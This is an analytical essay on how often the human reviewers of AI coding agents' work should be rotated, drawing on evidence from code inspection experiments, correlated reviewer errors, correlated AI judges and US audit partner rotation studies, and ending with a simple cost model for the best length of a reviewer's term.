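A reviewer cannot learn from a printed list that an agent's new change undoes a decision from the second week. At Microsoft, people reviewing a file for the first time made useful comments about half as often as those who had reviewed it before. Inspection studies therefore measure the benefit of a new reviewer in settings where lack of context does little harm. Suppose a new reviewer pays closer attention and finds 15% more of the defects they can recognise. If lack of context hides more than about 13%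 of defects from them, they will still find fewer in total than the previous reviewer.

Timing could make this worse. In Florida, most of the extra attention was gone by the second visit, while reviewers at Microsoft kept improving until about their fifth review of a file. If both patterns held on an agent project, new reviewers would lose their extra attention before they had learned enough to make full use of it.

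Inspectors can check the whole kitchen on every visit, and visits in Florida are six months apart on average. A reviewer on an agent project may instead review several pull requests a day. Each contains new changes, so the reviewer has less reason to assume that everything is as it was last time. That assumption is more tempting with the existing code and the basic design, which the reviewer has already accepted.

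The time a new reviewer spends reading the project before reviewing anything is therefore the closest equivalent to an inspector's first visit. Those hours are spent gaining context, but they are also when old defects are most likely to come to light, provided the newcomer looks for faults as well as trying to understand the project. A newcomer who starts with the next pull request misses this opportunity to find them.

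Some parts of agent review resemble an inspection, such as checking that every change has tests, that no passwords are in the code and that a new library's licence allows the project to use it. A different person could do this each time and would need almost no background on the project, although automated checks can already handle much of it.

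## Why an independent reader finds different errors

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers overlook different things. Even a second reviewer who knows the project and pays close attention can miss exactly what the first one missed.

For a second reading, two reviewers are independent if one missing a defect doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. Auditors and inspectors usually use "independent" to mean having no stake in the result. That matters too, because the factory auditors whom Short and colleagues studied reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit. But a reviewer with no stake can still share every blind spot of the person they replace, for instance because the same colleague trained them both.

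### The chance that both readers miss a defect

Call the two reviewers' detection probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses ρ. The chance that both miss a given defect is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The part before the plus sign is the chance that both reviewers miss an error if their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0). The part after it is how much that chance rises when they tend to overlook the same things. If ρ is negative, each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses, and the second part lowers the chance instead.

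If one reviewer finds 60% of defects and another finds 50%, and their misses are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of defects escape both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, about 32% escape both.

Suppose the better reviewer reads the work twice and misses the same things each time. Both detection probabilities are 0.6, ρ is 1, and 0.16 + 0.24 = 40% of defects escape, as many as after one reading. This is an extreme case, because real people correct some of their lapses on a second look. Still, a somewhat weaker colleague can easily be more useful as a second reader than the same expert reading again.

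### Why separate readers miss the same defects

Two reviewers who never speak to each other will still miss some of the same defects, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose a change has 20 defects, and each reviewer has a 0.1 chance of missing each of the ten easy ones and a 0.7 chance of missing each of the ten hard ones. The average reviewer then misses eight, or 40%. On average, two reviewers both miss 10 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.7² = 5 defects, compared with 3.2, or 16%, if their misses were unrelated. The overlap is larger because a defect the first reviewer misses is probably a hard one, so the second reviewer will probably miss it too.

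Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that applying one method twice always does worse than would be expected if the two applications were independent, unless every defect is equally hard to find. Combining two different methods can do better than would be expected under independence if the defects that are hard for one are easy for the other.

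They illustrated the theory with two railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. After training, 27 students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by testing the program. The average reader missed 42.6% of the faults. Two readers would both miss 24.4%, compared with about 18% if their misses were unrelated. A reader and a tester would both miss only 18.9%, even though testers found fewer faults than readers. For one fault, 94% of the testers missed it but only 15% of the readers did. With only 16 faults, the exact figures are uncertain, and only one of the two programs showed a reader and a tester sharing fewer misses than they would if their misses were unrelated.

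Larger experiments on shared misses come from N-fold inspection, in which several teams separately read the same requirements document (a description of what a program must do) and pool what they find. Martin and Tsai proposed the method in *N-Fold inspection* (1990) after a pilot study. In *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (1992), Schneider, Martin and Tsai gave nine teams a document with planted faults. According to *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, these were teams of three senior students with six hours each. A single team found 35.1% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%.

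That is a large gain, but *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) points out that nine teams with unrelated misses would have found 98% of the faults. The actual teams found 78%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues ran similar experiments with shorter documents. In one, seven teams looked for 18 faults in the requirements for a costume shop's software. Each fault was missed by at least one team, and three were missed by all seven. From a fitted model, the researchers estimate that final-year students would find at most about 80% of faults, and first-year students about 60%, however many teams take part. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests that adding people of the same kind eventually stops helping.

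These results give a rough idea of how large ρ is:

| Pair | Both would miss if unrelated | Both miss | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two code readers (Littlewood and colleagues) | 18% | 24% | 0.26 |
| Two testers (Littlewood and colleagues) | 23% | 31% | 0.29 |
| A code reader and a tester (Littlewood and colleagues) | 21% | 19% | −0.07 |
| Two teams of final-year students (Kantorowitz and colleagues' model) | 41% | 50% | 0.38 |

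So a correlation of around 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for two people who read in the same way without consulting each other. At that correlation, the reviewers who find 60% and 50% of defects would together miss about 27%. All of these readers were students, and none was reviewing an agent's work.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known evidence that separate people make the same mistakes comes from programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each program on a million random tests and compared its answers with those of a trusted version.

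Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at the precision the program used. At least two forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities often failed together, so a shared teacher can't be the whole explanation.

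Writing a program is different from reviewing one, and the failure rates here were far lower than any reviewer's miss rate. But a reviewer who would have made the same mistake about cosines is unlikely to notice it in an agent's code, and replacing them with someone who has the same gap in their mathematics is unlikely to help.

### Reviewers with no findings in common

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports on 88 inspections of new code for a commercial product at Lucent Technologies over 18 months. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Reviewers on the same team rarely found the same defect, and the median overlap in what they found while reading alone was zero.

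Low overlap between reviewers' findings doesn't show that their misses were independent. Suppose a program has 100 defects and two reviewers each find a different ten. They have no findings in common, yet they both miss 80 defects, almost exactly the 81 expected if their misses were independent. At Lucent, a typical piece of code had about 300 lines, and inspections found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, or roughly four per piece. With so few findings, there was little chance of overlap. Porter and colleagues also didn't know how many defects remained, so the correlation between reviewers' misses can't be calculated.

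Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two separate teams didn't help either. This is surprising, because four reviewers should find about twice as much as two if each finds as much as before and none of their findings overlap. Porter and colleagues point out that larger teams dismissed more suspected defects in their meetings, some of which may have been real. The result could also be due to chance, since only 13 inspections used a team of four. The safest reading for a project is that a second reviewer is worth having and that the case for a third or fourth is weaker.

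### Changing the person or the way of reading

A replacement reviewer often comes from the same organisation as the person leaving and has much the same training. The 2025 study of nuclear software tested whether using different people or different methods does more to stop two reviewers from missing the same defects. In the study, 23 engineering students at Ohio State University looked for defects in requirements documents, sometimes with a checklist and sometimes by building a model of the requirements, which a tool then ran through a set of scenarios. The researchers combined the students' individual results into imaginary pairs.

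| Share of defects that both members missed | Short documents | Medium documents | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used a checklist | 15% | 50% | 53% |
| Both used modelling | 5% | 26% | 29% |
| One used each method | 3% | 22% | 25% |

The mixed pairs did best even though one member used the weaker method. Pairing a computer science student with an electrical engineering student made no detectable difference. The researchers think the shared training and documents outweighed the difference in degrees, which were not very far apart anyway.

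They also tried to separate misses caused by missing knowledge from ordinary slips. In one group using checklists on short documents, students missed 39% of defects, and they attributed 34 of those 39 points to missing knowledge, which they inferred from whether the student had found related defects. If the estimate is roughly right, a second reading by the same student would recover few of the misses, so the assumption that ρ is close to 1 for one person reading twice is approximately correct.

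A team that changes its reviewer but gives the newcomer the same checklist may therefore gain less than it expects. If the previous reviewer read each change line by line, the newcomer might add more by running the program or by following one customer's order from start to finish. A dedicated reviewer could switch methods too. Neither experiment tested how much of the benefit of a new reviewer that would recover, because every pair in both consisted of two different students.

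### Old defects need a second reading

The calculations above assume that both reviewers read the same work, but after an ordinary changeover each pull request has still had only one reader. The new reviewer's independence helps find defects the project has already accepted only if they also review earlier pull requests.

Some of those defects will surface anyway, when a new change touches the faulty code or a user complains. Others are hard to notice when reviewing new work, because that work is consistent with them. If the first reviewer accepted a design that never deletes customers' records, every later pull request that follows the design will look correct.

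Suppose the first hundred pull requests contained 100 defects and the outgoing reviewer, with a detection probability of 0.6, missed 40. If a newcomer with a detection probability of 0.5 rereads all of that work, the number of old defects they find depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Old defects the newcomer finds | Old defects that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
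| 0.3 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
| Any, but the newcomer reads only new work | 0 | 40 |

Rereading is slow. When reading alone, Lucent's developers generally kept to 300 lines in up to two hours, or about 150 lines an hour. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) gives a similar typical rate of a thousand lines a day. At Lucent's pace, a newcomer would need about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read 100,000 lines. The 800,000 lines of GitHub's port would take more than two and a half years. Counting everyone's time, including meetings, Lucent's inspections took a median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines.

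On any large agent project, a new reviewer can reread only part of the accepted work. The obvious places to start are the main design decisions and the code that handles money, passwords or private data, because a missed defect there can do the most harm. The fresh look claimed for new audit partners likewise depends on someone reopening old judgements. A project can also get a second reading without changing reviewers, by having an outsider read the work at intervals.

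### How a newcomer loses independence

The quickest ways to learn a project also tend to pass on the previous reviewer's mistakes. A reviewer might leave notes explaining why the site must not store private pages, which their successor needs to know, but also write that the payment code is sound. A busy successor will then check other code instead, and if the first reviewer was wrong, both will have missed the defect.

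There is some evidence from forecasting that people who see each other's judgements make more of the same errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses 1,894 participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who worked in 281 teams and could see their teammates' forecasts. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions and each person's accuracy, teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Forecasters who shared only their training showed no such increase. In the nuclear software experiment, by contrast, a shared method did matter, perhaps because a reading method determines what a person examines.

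The 15% increase is modest, which suggests that notes need not ruin a second reading. Controlling the order in which the newcomer sees the material may be enough to protect that reading. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that people who commit to a private judgement first can contribute something new, while early advice can supply knowledge they lack. The outgoing reviewer could therefore keep facts and reasons in one file and verdicts in another. The newcomer would read the facts, examine some of the old work, write down any concerns, and only then open the verdicts.

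The agent's own summaries are harder to avoid, since both reviewers probably relied on them. Suppose an agent describes a change as tidying up the discount code but doesn't mention that the program now rounds each item's price instead of the total. The first reviewer checks whether the code is tidier and approves it. A newcomer who starts from the same description will probably check the same thing. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide separately can still make correlated errors when they rely on similar information.

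Asking the agent to explain the project carries the same risk. It saves hours of reading, but if the agent has misunderstood a requirement, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake. Newcomers can guard against this by reading the original request and the code before the summary, at least for the parts they choose to reread. Sumner did something similar on Bun when he withheld the first agent's reasoning from the agents that reviewed its work.

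### Sharing one AI reviewer

Many teams now also run an AI review tool on every pull request. If the outgoing and incoming reviewers rely on the same tool, both will miss the errors it misses. Switching tools only partly solves this, because different AI models make many of the same mistakes.

Researchers have measured this mostly with AI judges, language models that grade or label other material. They often convert the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, with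 ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

It is less clear whether mixing models from different developers helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. By the formula, adding a second judge raises the effective number from 1 to 1.3 if it is from the same family, or to 1.5 if it is from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a clear family difference in one dataset, but concluded that changing the family, the prompt or the training seed does not remove shared errors. None of these tasks was code review, so the figures are only a rough guide to what two review tools would miss.

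The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar errors, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. The models it tested are now well out of date, but the later studies suggest that shared errors persist.

There is little evidence on how much sharing a tool makes people's own misses overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI help with forecasting as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source that is always available. But AI help can also make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer diagnosis experiment, people who had AI help on their first 15 cases and none on the next 15 scored 18.4 on a measure of shared errors in the later cases, compared with 31.9 for people who never had help.

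Those people had apparently learned something from the AI, and they made the later diagnoses without it. A reviewer who reads with the tool's comments open, by contrast, may stop looking where the tool found nothing. Until someone measures this on code, the cautious approach is for newcomers to reread old work before running the tool.

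## What audit partner rotation costs and what it finds

A new reviewer who rereads accepted work may find old defects, but somebody has to pay for the extra hours. Financial auditing offers the best evidence on both the cost and the defects found, because the law requires changeovers, audit firms record their hours, and companies must publicly correct accounts that turn out to be materially wrong. Auditors also need far more context than restaurant or factory inspectors do, since they must understand a company's business to judge its accounts.

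A lead partner at an accounting firm runs the audit of a company's annual accounts and is responsible for the firm's opinion on them. Staff do most of the work, and a second partner, the review partner, checks the lead partner's judgements. At large public companies in the US, the median audit takes about 6,530 hours, of which the lead partner works 293 and the review partner 51.

### The five-year rule

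American accountants have rotated lead audit partners since the 1970s, when their professional body set a norm of five years but allowed extensions to seven. A partner could return after two years away. Congress tightened the limits in 2002, after the energy company Enron went bankrupt and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Lead and review partners must now leave a client's audit after five consecutive years and stay off it for another five.

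Harvey Pitt, then chair of the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was among the first to call the expected benefit of rotation a "fresh look". An incoming partner did not approve last year's procedures and has no friendship with the client's managers to protect. In letters to the SEC in 2003, many large audit firms agreed that a fresh look was valuable. They also argued that knowing the client and keeping continuity in the team improve audits, and often asked that partners, especially review partners, be allowed to return sooner. The firms had a commercial interest in these arguments because they bear much of the cost of a changeover.

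Pitt himself described the drawback of rotation by speaking as an imaginary auditor. In the first two years, the auditor says, "I am not smart enough to know where all the problems are". In the last year or two, the auditor knows the client is about to go to someone else and stops caring. If Pitt was right, a five-year limit weakens the audit in up to four of the five years.

European rules require companies to invite bids from other audit firms after ten years, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020) explains, whereas an American company can keep the same firm and change only the partner.

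### Quality over a partner's term

Until recently, American companies did not have to name their audit partners, so outsiders could rarely tell when one had changed. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, identified these changes using confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms. The records covered 17,903 annual audits of 3,333 companies by six large firms between 2008 and 2014. In that period, the firms changed the lead partner 3,852 times.

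The researchers compared each company with itself at different points in a partner's term, allowing for the year, the company's finances and the audit firm's own rating of the risk. Their simplest measure of quality was whether the company later had to correct its accounts (a restatement). Others included warnings about weak internal controls, statistical scores for fraud risk, and the results of inspections by the PCAOB and by the audit firms themselves.

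Almost none of these measures changed over the five years. Companies later restated 17% of the accounts, and that share fell by a statistically insignificant 0.2 percentage points with each year of the partner's term. The margin of error allows a rise of at most about one percentage point between the first year and the fifth. If partners were rapidly losing their vigilance, or starting out badly uninformed, the share of restated accounts would probably have changed more.

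The inspection results are less conclusive. PCAOB inspectors found too little evidence to support the auditor's opinion in 34% of the audits they examined. This measures the auditor's work more directly than restatements do, but it was available for only 1,557 audits, and the estimated change in that share over a partner's term is compatible with anything from a five-point fall to a nine-point rise. The firms' internal inspections found major failings in 8.8% of audits. This share rose by 0.8 points a year, but the trend was just short of the usual standard of significance, and Gipper and colleagues rightly treat it with caution. Still, partners' work could deteriorate somewhat without producing many more restatements.

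The published version of the research, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), reaches the same overall conclusion, finding no average decline in quality over a partner's term and little sign of a fresh-look benefit. In the restaurant inspections, by contrast, reported violations dropped as soon as an inspector returned. One possible reason for the difference is that an audit partner who becomes careless may still have to satisfy the review partner, the PCAOB and investors who can sue. Often nobody checks what a lone reviewer of an agent's work has approved.

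### The hours a changeover adds

The costs of a changeover are clearer than any effect on quality. The table compares each year of a partner's term with the third year, using estimates from the 2017 version. For review partners, the years are those of the review partner's own term.

| Year of the term | Audit fee | Hours, whole team | Hours, lead partner | Hours, review partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
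| First | −1.4% | +2.2% | +2.8% | +4.4% |
| Second | −0.4%* | +0.9% | +1.4%* | +1.6%* |
| Fourth | +0.8%* | −0.6%* | −4.6% | −1.3%* |
| Fifth | +0.7%* | +0.3%* | −15.5% | −7.7% |

\* Not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

For a median audit, the first-year increase is about 144 hours and the second-year increase is about 59. Together they are 0.6% of the roughly 33,000 hours that five such audits take.

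The fall in fees costs the audit firm money but doesn't represent extra work. Clients seem to use a new partner's arrival to bargain, since the first-year discount was significant only in cities where audit firms compete strongly. A company that reviews its own agents' work would not face this cost.

These averages combine changes that the five-year limit required with changes that came earlier. Gipper and colleagues also estimated the two separately. The first year after a required change took about 1.5% more hours than the third year of a term, and the first year after an early change took about 4.5% more. Early changes may take more hours partly because the new partner lacks time to prepare, but they also tend to happen on troubled audits, which need more work whoever is in charge.

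Even the larger figure would be a poor estimate for an agent project with one reviewer. The lead partner works only about 4.5% of the hours on an audit, and the people who do most of the remaining work usually stay when the partner leaves. They can tell the new partner why the company values its inventory in a certain way, or which subsidiary caused trouble two years ago. A lone reviewer's successor usually has no colleagues like this to ask.

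A change of audit firm is a closer comparison, because the whole team leaves. Audits in the first year with a new firm took about 9% more hours than in the first year of an ordinary partner change, or nearly 600 more hours on a median audit. The fee was about 15% lower, because new firms typically underprice their first audit to win the client and raise the fee later. PCAOB inspectors were also 14 percentage points more likely to find that the audit lacked sufficient evidence, but this difference had disappeared by about the fourth year.

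This suggests that auditors do worse work while nobody on the team knows the client, even when they spend more time on it. The evidence is thin, though. If the PCAOB had chosen audits at random, only about 36 of the 1,551 inspected audits in this analysis would have been a new firm's first. Companies also change auditors when their accounts are in a bad state or when they have disagreed with the old auditor about them, so some of these audits would have been hard for any auditor.

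New firms were also more likely to report serious weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Gipper and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity with the client, but the cause could equally be a fresh look at weaknesses the old auditor had come to accept.

### Learning the client before the change

Audit firms know years ahead when a partner must leave, and can have the successor shadow the outgoing partner before taking over. Nobody recorded this in the PCAOB data, so Gipper and colleagues inferred it from partners' hours. They split the companies into larger and smaller halves and looked at the hours around a change:

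| Compared with the third year of a term | Larger clients | Smaller clients |
|---|---|---|
| All partners' hours in the outgoing partner's fifth year | +3.9% | +0.5%* |
| Lead partner's own hours in the fifth year | −15.8% | −15.7% |
| New lead partner's hours in the first year | −0.1%* | +5.7% |

\* Not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

At larger clients, partners as a group worked more hours in the last year before rotation, even though the outgoing lead partner worked fewer. The new lead partner then needed no extra hours. At smaller clients, the extra hours came after the rotation. Shadowing therefore seems to move much of the learning earlier rather than remove it. Firms reportedly begin preparing up to two years before a successor takes over a large client.

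On a median audit, the partners together work about 358 hours. In the average fifth year, the lead partner works about 45 fewer hours while the partners' total rises by about 9, so the other partners must work about 54 more. This rough estimate combines total partner hours from 2008–2011 with lead partner hours from 2012–2014, and would be wrong if partners' habits changed between the two periods.

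The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the conclusion that firms don't use shadowing at smaller clients. Lead partners there also cut their hours by almost 16% in the final year, yet total partner hours did not fall. Other partners probably made up the difference, unless lead partners had cut back less in the earlier period.

Successors with more general audit experience also evidently found a new client easier to learn. Newer partners worked about 5% more hours in their first year with a client than in their third, while more experienced partners worked about the same in both.

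Shadowing may also explain why researchers find so little benefit from a fresh look. Gipper told CPA Practice Advisor that the lack of benefit probably reflects firms' efforts to prevent disruption, such as shadowing. A successor who spends a year beside the outgoing partner learns the client, but may also learn which accounts the partner considers safe. No study in the rotation debate has compared how many old errors new partners find with and without shadowing, so projects considering an overlap between reviewers can't be sure how it would affect the new reviewer's ability to find old errors.

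### Old errors that newcomers find

One of Gipper and colleagues' measures, how often companies announced a restatement of earlier accounts, did change over the partner's term. Companies made such announcements in 5.9% of the years studied, and the rate fell by about half a percentage point with each year of the term. An announcement was therefore about two percentage points more likely in a partner's first year than in the fifth, or about one extra for every 50 partners.

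This is compatible with the finding that restatements did not change, because the two measures use different dates. Suppose a company overstates its sales for 2015, when Ana is the lead partner. Ben takes over for 2016 and notices the mistake, and the company announces a restatement. The faulty accounts belong to Ana's term and the announcement to Ben's. If announcements are more common early in a term while faulty accounts are equally common throughout, new partners are finding errors their predecessors missed, but are missing as many themselves as partners later in their terms do.

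Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found the same pattern using a different source of partner names. Companies sometimes copy their audit partner into published correspondence with the SEC, so a new name reveals a change. Companies with a new partner published faulty accounts about as often as those that kept theirs, but they discovered and announced more past errors.

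These companies also increased their valuation allowances for deferred tax. A company that has lost money can often count the future tax savings from those losses as an asset, and the allowance reduces that asset by the portion the company will probably never use. The right allowance depends on how optimistic one is about future profits. Larger allowances suggest that new partners questioned judgements their predecessors had accepted, as supporters of rotation hope they will.

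When the lead and review partners changed together, the rate of announcements in the first year was about another two percentage points higher. Perhaps a partner who stays vouches for the old decisions, giving the newcomer less reason to reopen them. Alternatively, firms may replace both partners on audits where they already suspect a problem.

A rise in announcements doesn't prove that new partners notice more errors. An outgoing partner may have noticed the error and hoped it would never matter, because admitting it would mean admitting a bad audit. The successor has no such reason to keep quiet. Investors benefit either way, but if the old partner already knew, rotation didn't improve detection, and that partner could have reported the error without rotation if the penalty for doing so had been smaller.

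### Studies that find harm

Another American study, *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020), found some evidence of harm that Gipper and colleagues did not. The researchers searched 1.3 million company filings for statements that a partner had left because of the five-year limit, and found only 171 usable cases. They compared up to two years on either side of each change and saw no improvement in audit quality. New partners appeared to let through more material errors, particularly when the audit firm itself had not served the client for long. The researchers urge caution because the sample is small and such errors are rare. Companies that choose to explain a partner change in their filings may also be unusual.

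Litt, Sharma and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (2014), finding that the quality of companies' accounts was lower in a new partner's first two years than in the previous partner's last two. Sharma, Tanyi and Litt found in *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017) that after a change of partner, fees rose and companies published their audited accounts later.

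| Researchers | How they identified a partner change | What followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gipper and colleagues | Confidential records from six audit firms | No general change in quality, more announced restatements, lower fees |
| Laurion and colleagues | Names in letters to and from the SEC | No change in new errors, more old errors discovered |
| Kuang and colleagues | Companies' own statements | Some evidence of more new errors |
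| Litt and colleagues | Assumed a change five years after a new audit firm arrived | Lower quality for two years |
| Sharma and colleagues | The same assumption | Higher fees and later accounts |

The last two studies assume that partners change at the five-year limit. In the PCAOB records, 38% of changes came earlier, so many of the assumed dates must be wrong. Random errors of this kind would normally make an effect harder to detect, so they don't by themselves explain why these studies found one.

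A better explanation is that the companies they chose had all recently changed audit firms, so when the first partner left, the firm had worked with the client for only about five years. Kuang and colleagues also found harm mainly where the firm's relationship with the client was short. Perhaps losing a partner does most damage when few other people have had time to learn the client. If so, rotating reviewers could be especially harmful on a young agent project, where everyone's knowledge is recent.

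But Sharma and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. They found that a company's later partner changes still brought higher fees and delays, even though the audit firm had known the company for longer by then. They conclude that the firm's knowledge doesn't fully replace the departing partner's. The two findings are compatible if the rest of the team can prevent serious errors but the new partner still needs time to catch up.

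The conflict over fees may also come from the choice of companies. A new audit firm starts with a large discount and then raises its price, so researchers who look at fees five years after the firm's arrival may be seeing the last of those increases. Sharma and colleagues found stronger effects outside the four biggest audit firms, while Gipper and colleagues drew their sample entirely from six of the largest. But the choice of audit firms doesn't explain why Sharma and colleagues also found stronger effects at larger clients, where changeovers appear smoothest in the PCAOB records.

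### Measures, countries and the limit itself

In many studies, researchers judge an audit by the company's accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs before any cash moves. Some accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and managers can skew these estimates to make profits look better. Researchers predict what a company's accruals should be and treat large deviations as a sign of weak auditing, although an unusual year for the business can also cause them.

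Gipper and colleagues show how easily this measure can mislead. With basic statistical controls, deviations shrank significantly over a partner's term, which suggested that audits improved with experience. The effect was no longer significant when they added controls such as sales growth and the firm's risk rating, and it shrank a little further when they compared each company only with itself. With total accruals and their strictest controls, the effect was zero. Other researchers using similar data and only the basic controls could have honestly reported that long terms are good for quality.

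Results from other countries are just as mixed. According to Gipper and colleagues' literature review, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that quality fell with long partner terms, Chen and colleagues (2008) found that it rose, and Chi and Huang (2005) found that it rose and then fell. Many of the foreign studies cover periods before five-year limits became common, so they include partners who stayed much longer than American rules now allow.

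Recent studies of American public companies can't show how audit quality changes after a partner's fifth year, because the five-year limit forces partners to rotate off by then. If partners tended to become careless in their eighth year, no one would be able to observe it. Steady audit quality over the five years is therefore consistent with the limit either working well or serving no purpose. Gipper and colleagues make this point and say their results don't show that five years is the best length.

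American non-profits, where the law doesn't limit how long an audit partner can serve, give some indication of what happens when partners stay longer. Audit firms generally move partners off these clients after seven years, though not all have such a policy. Fitzgerald and colleagues studied how auditors reported weak internal controls at non-profits, and their results are consistent with partners growing too close to their clients over time. But non-profits attract less attention from investors and regulators, so longer terms may not be the only explanation.

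### Working for a successor

Researchers have been able to study the corrections that auditors in China required before a company published its accounts. Restatements record only errors that escaped the audit, so these corrections are closer to a reviewer's comments on a pull request. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, examined 6,341 audits with such records. Corrections were more frequent in a new partner's first year, as supporters of the fresh look would expect. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, before the rotation took place.

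A departing partner knows that a colleague will soon go through the files, which is a reason not to coast through the final year like Pitt's imaginary auditor. Suppose a company has been recording some sales a few weeks early, and the partner has let it pass because the amounts were small. Nobody else is likely to raise the matter while the partner expects to stay, but once a successor is due, the partner can either insist on a correction now or risk a colleague finding the problem next year. The prospect of being checked may improve the work even if the successor never finds anything.

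Making more corrections doesn't prove that an audit was better, because the company's draft accounts might have been worse that year, or the partner might have demanded trivial changes to leave a tidy file. But neither possibility explains very well why corrections would rise both before and after a required change of partner.

The American data show no comparable improvement in the final year. Lead partners worked about 15% fewer hours, and the accounts they approved were no less likely to need restating. This may be because American partners already expect a PCAOB inspector or a shareholders' lawyer to check their work, so a successor adds little pressure. The successor may also already be shadowing the partner and doing part of the final year's work. Restatements are also a cruder measure, and could miss a modest increase in the errors partners caught before publication.

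Reviewers of agents' work are often more like the partner who expects to stay. Telling them that a named colleague will reread a sample of the work might make them more careful. No one has tested this, and it would probably work only if the colleague actually reread it.

### How firms choose successors

Firms also replace partners before the limit, mostly for reasons other than getting a new perspective on the audit. In *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz examined 3,973 partner changes at the same six firms. Early changes that were not explained by an ordinary event, such as retirement, promotion or temporary leave, were associated with serious quality problems. The departing partners went on to manage fewer and less risky public clients and received lower ratings from their firms.

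In the 2017 paper, a company's accounts were 2.6 percentage points more likely to need restating in the year before an unexplained early change of partner, and a PCAOB inspection was 13.9 points more likely to produce a severe finding. Under the new partner, accounts were not significantly more likely to need restating than in any other partner's first year. A bad inspection may have prompted some of these changes.

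For early changes, firms chose incoming partners who were more senior, had a record of good audits and had more time for the client. An improvement after an early change may therefore come from a better or less busy partner. If so, a study that mixes early and required changes will overstate the effect of rotation.

### Partners who return

A term limit also has to define what counts as leaving. When American regulators were drafting the current rules, some commentators warned that a short absence would let a partner keep dealing with the company's managers as a "relationship partner" while someone else officially led the audit, and then return to lead it again. The final rules require a full five years off the audit.

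Chang and colleagues (2025) describe another way around a limit, in which Chinese partners avoid reaching the five-year maximum by stepping off an audit in year four and returning a year later. If the rule counts only consecutive years, the break restarts the count, and a partner could lead the audit in eight of nine years.

The value of the year away depends on the stand-in. A colleague who expects to hand the client back has little reason to get to know it, and even less to embarrass the returning partner. But medical device plants had fewer recalls when a colleague had inspected the plant between two visits by the same investigator, so even a short interruption may help if the stand-in does a real inspection. A rule that counts a partner's total years with a client, not just consecutive ones, would remove the reason to arrange a break just to restart the count.

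## Estimating how long a reviewer should stay

A new reviewer needs time to learn the project, and one who stays may become less attentive over time. A team that estimates both losses in hours can calculate the length of stay that minimizes their total. The result in weeks is only as reliable as the inputs, most of which are assumptions, but the calculation also shows which inputs matter and when a term limit isn't worth having.

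### Adding up the two costs

A new reviewer needs C hours to learn the project before reviewing well. A team that changes reviewers every T weeks therefore spends an average of C/T hours a week on this learning.

Let d be the number of defects in a week's work, V the hours the project loses for each one that escapes, and δ (delta) the amount by which the reviewer's detection probability falls each week through habituation. After t weeks, the reviewer misses an extra share δt of the defects, which costs dVδt hours that week. If h stands for dVδ, the extra loss climbs from zero at the start of the term to hT at the end and averages hT/2. The total weekly cost is

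C/T + hT/2

Lengthening the term by a week lowers the first part by about C/T² and raises the second by h/2. The total is lowest where these cancel out, which gives the best term:

T* = √(2C/h)

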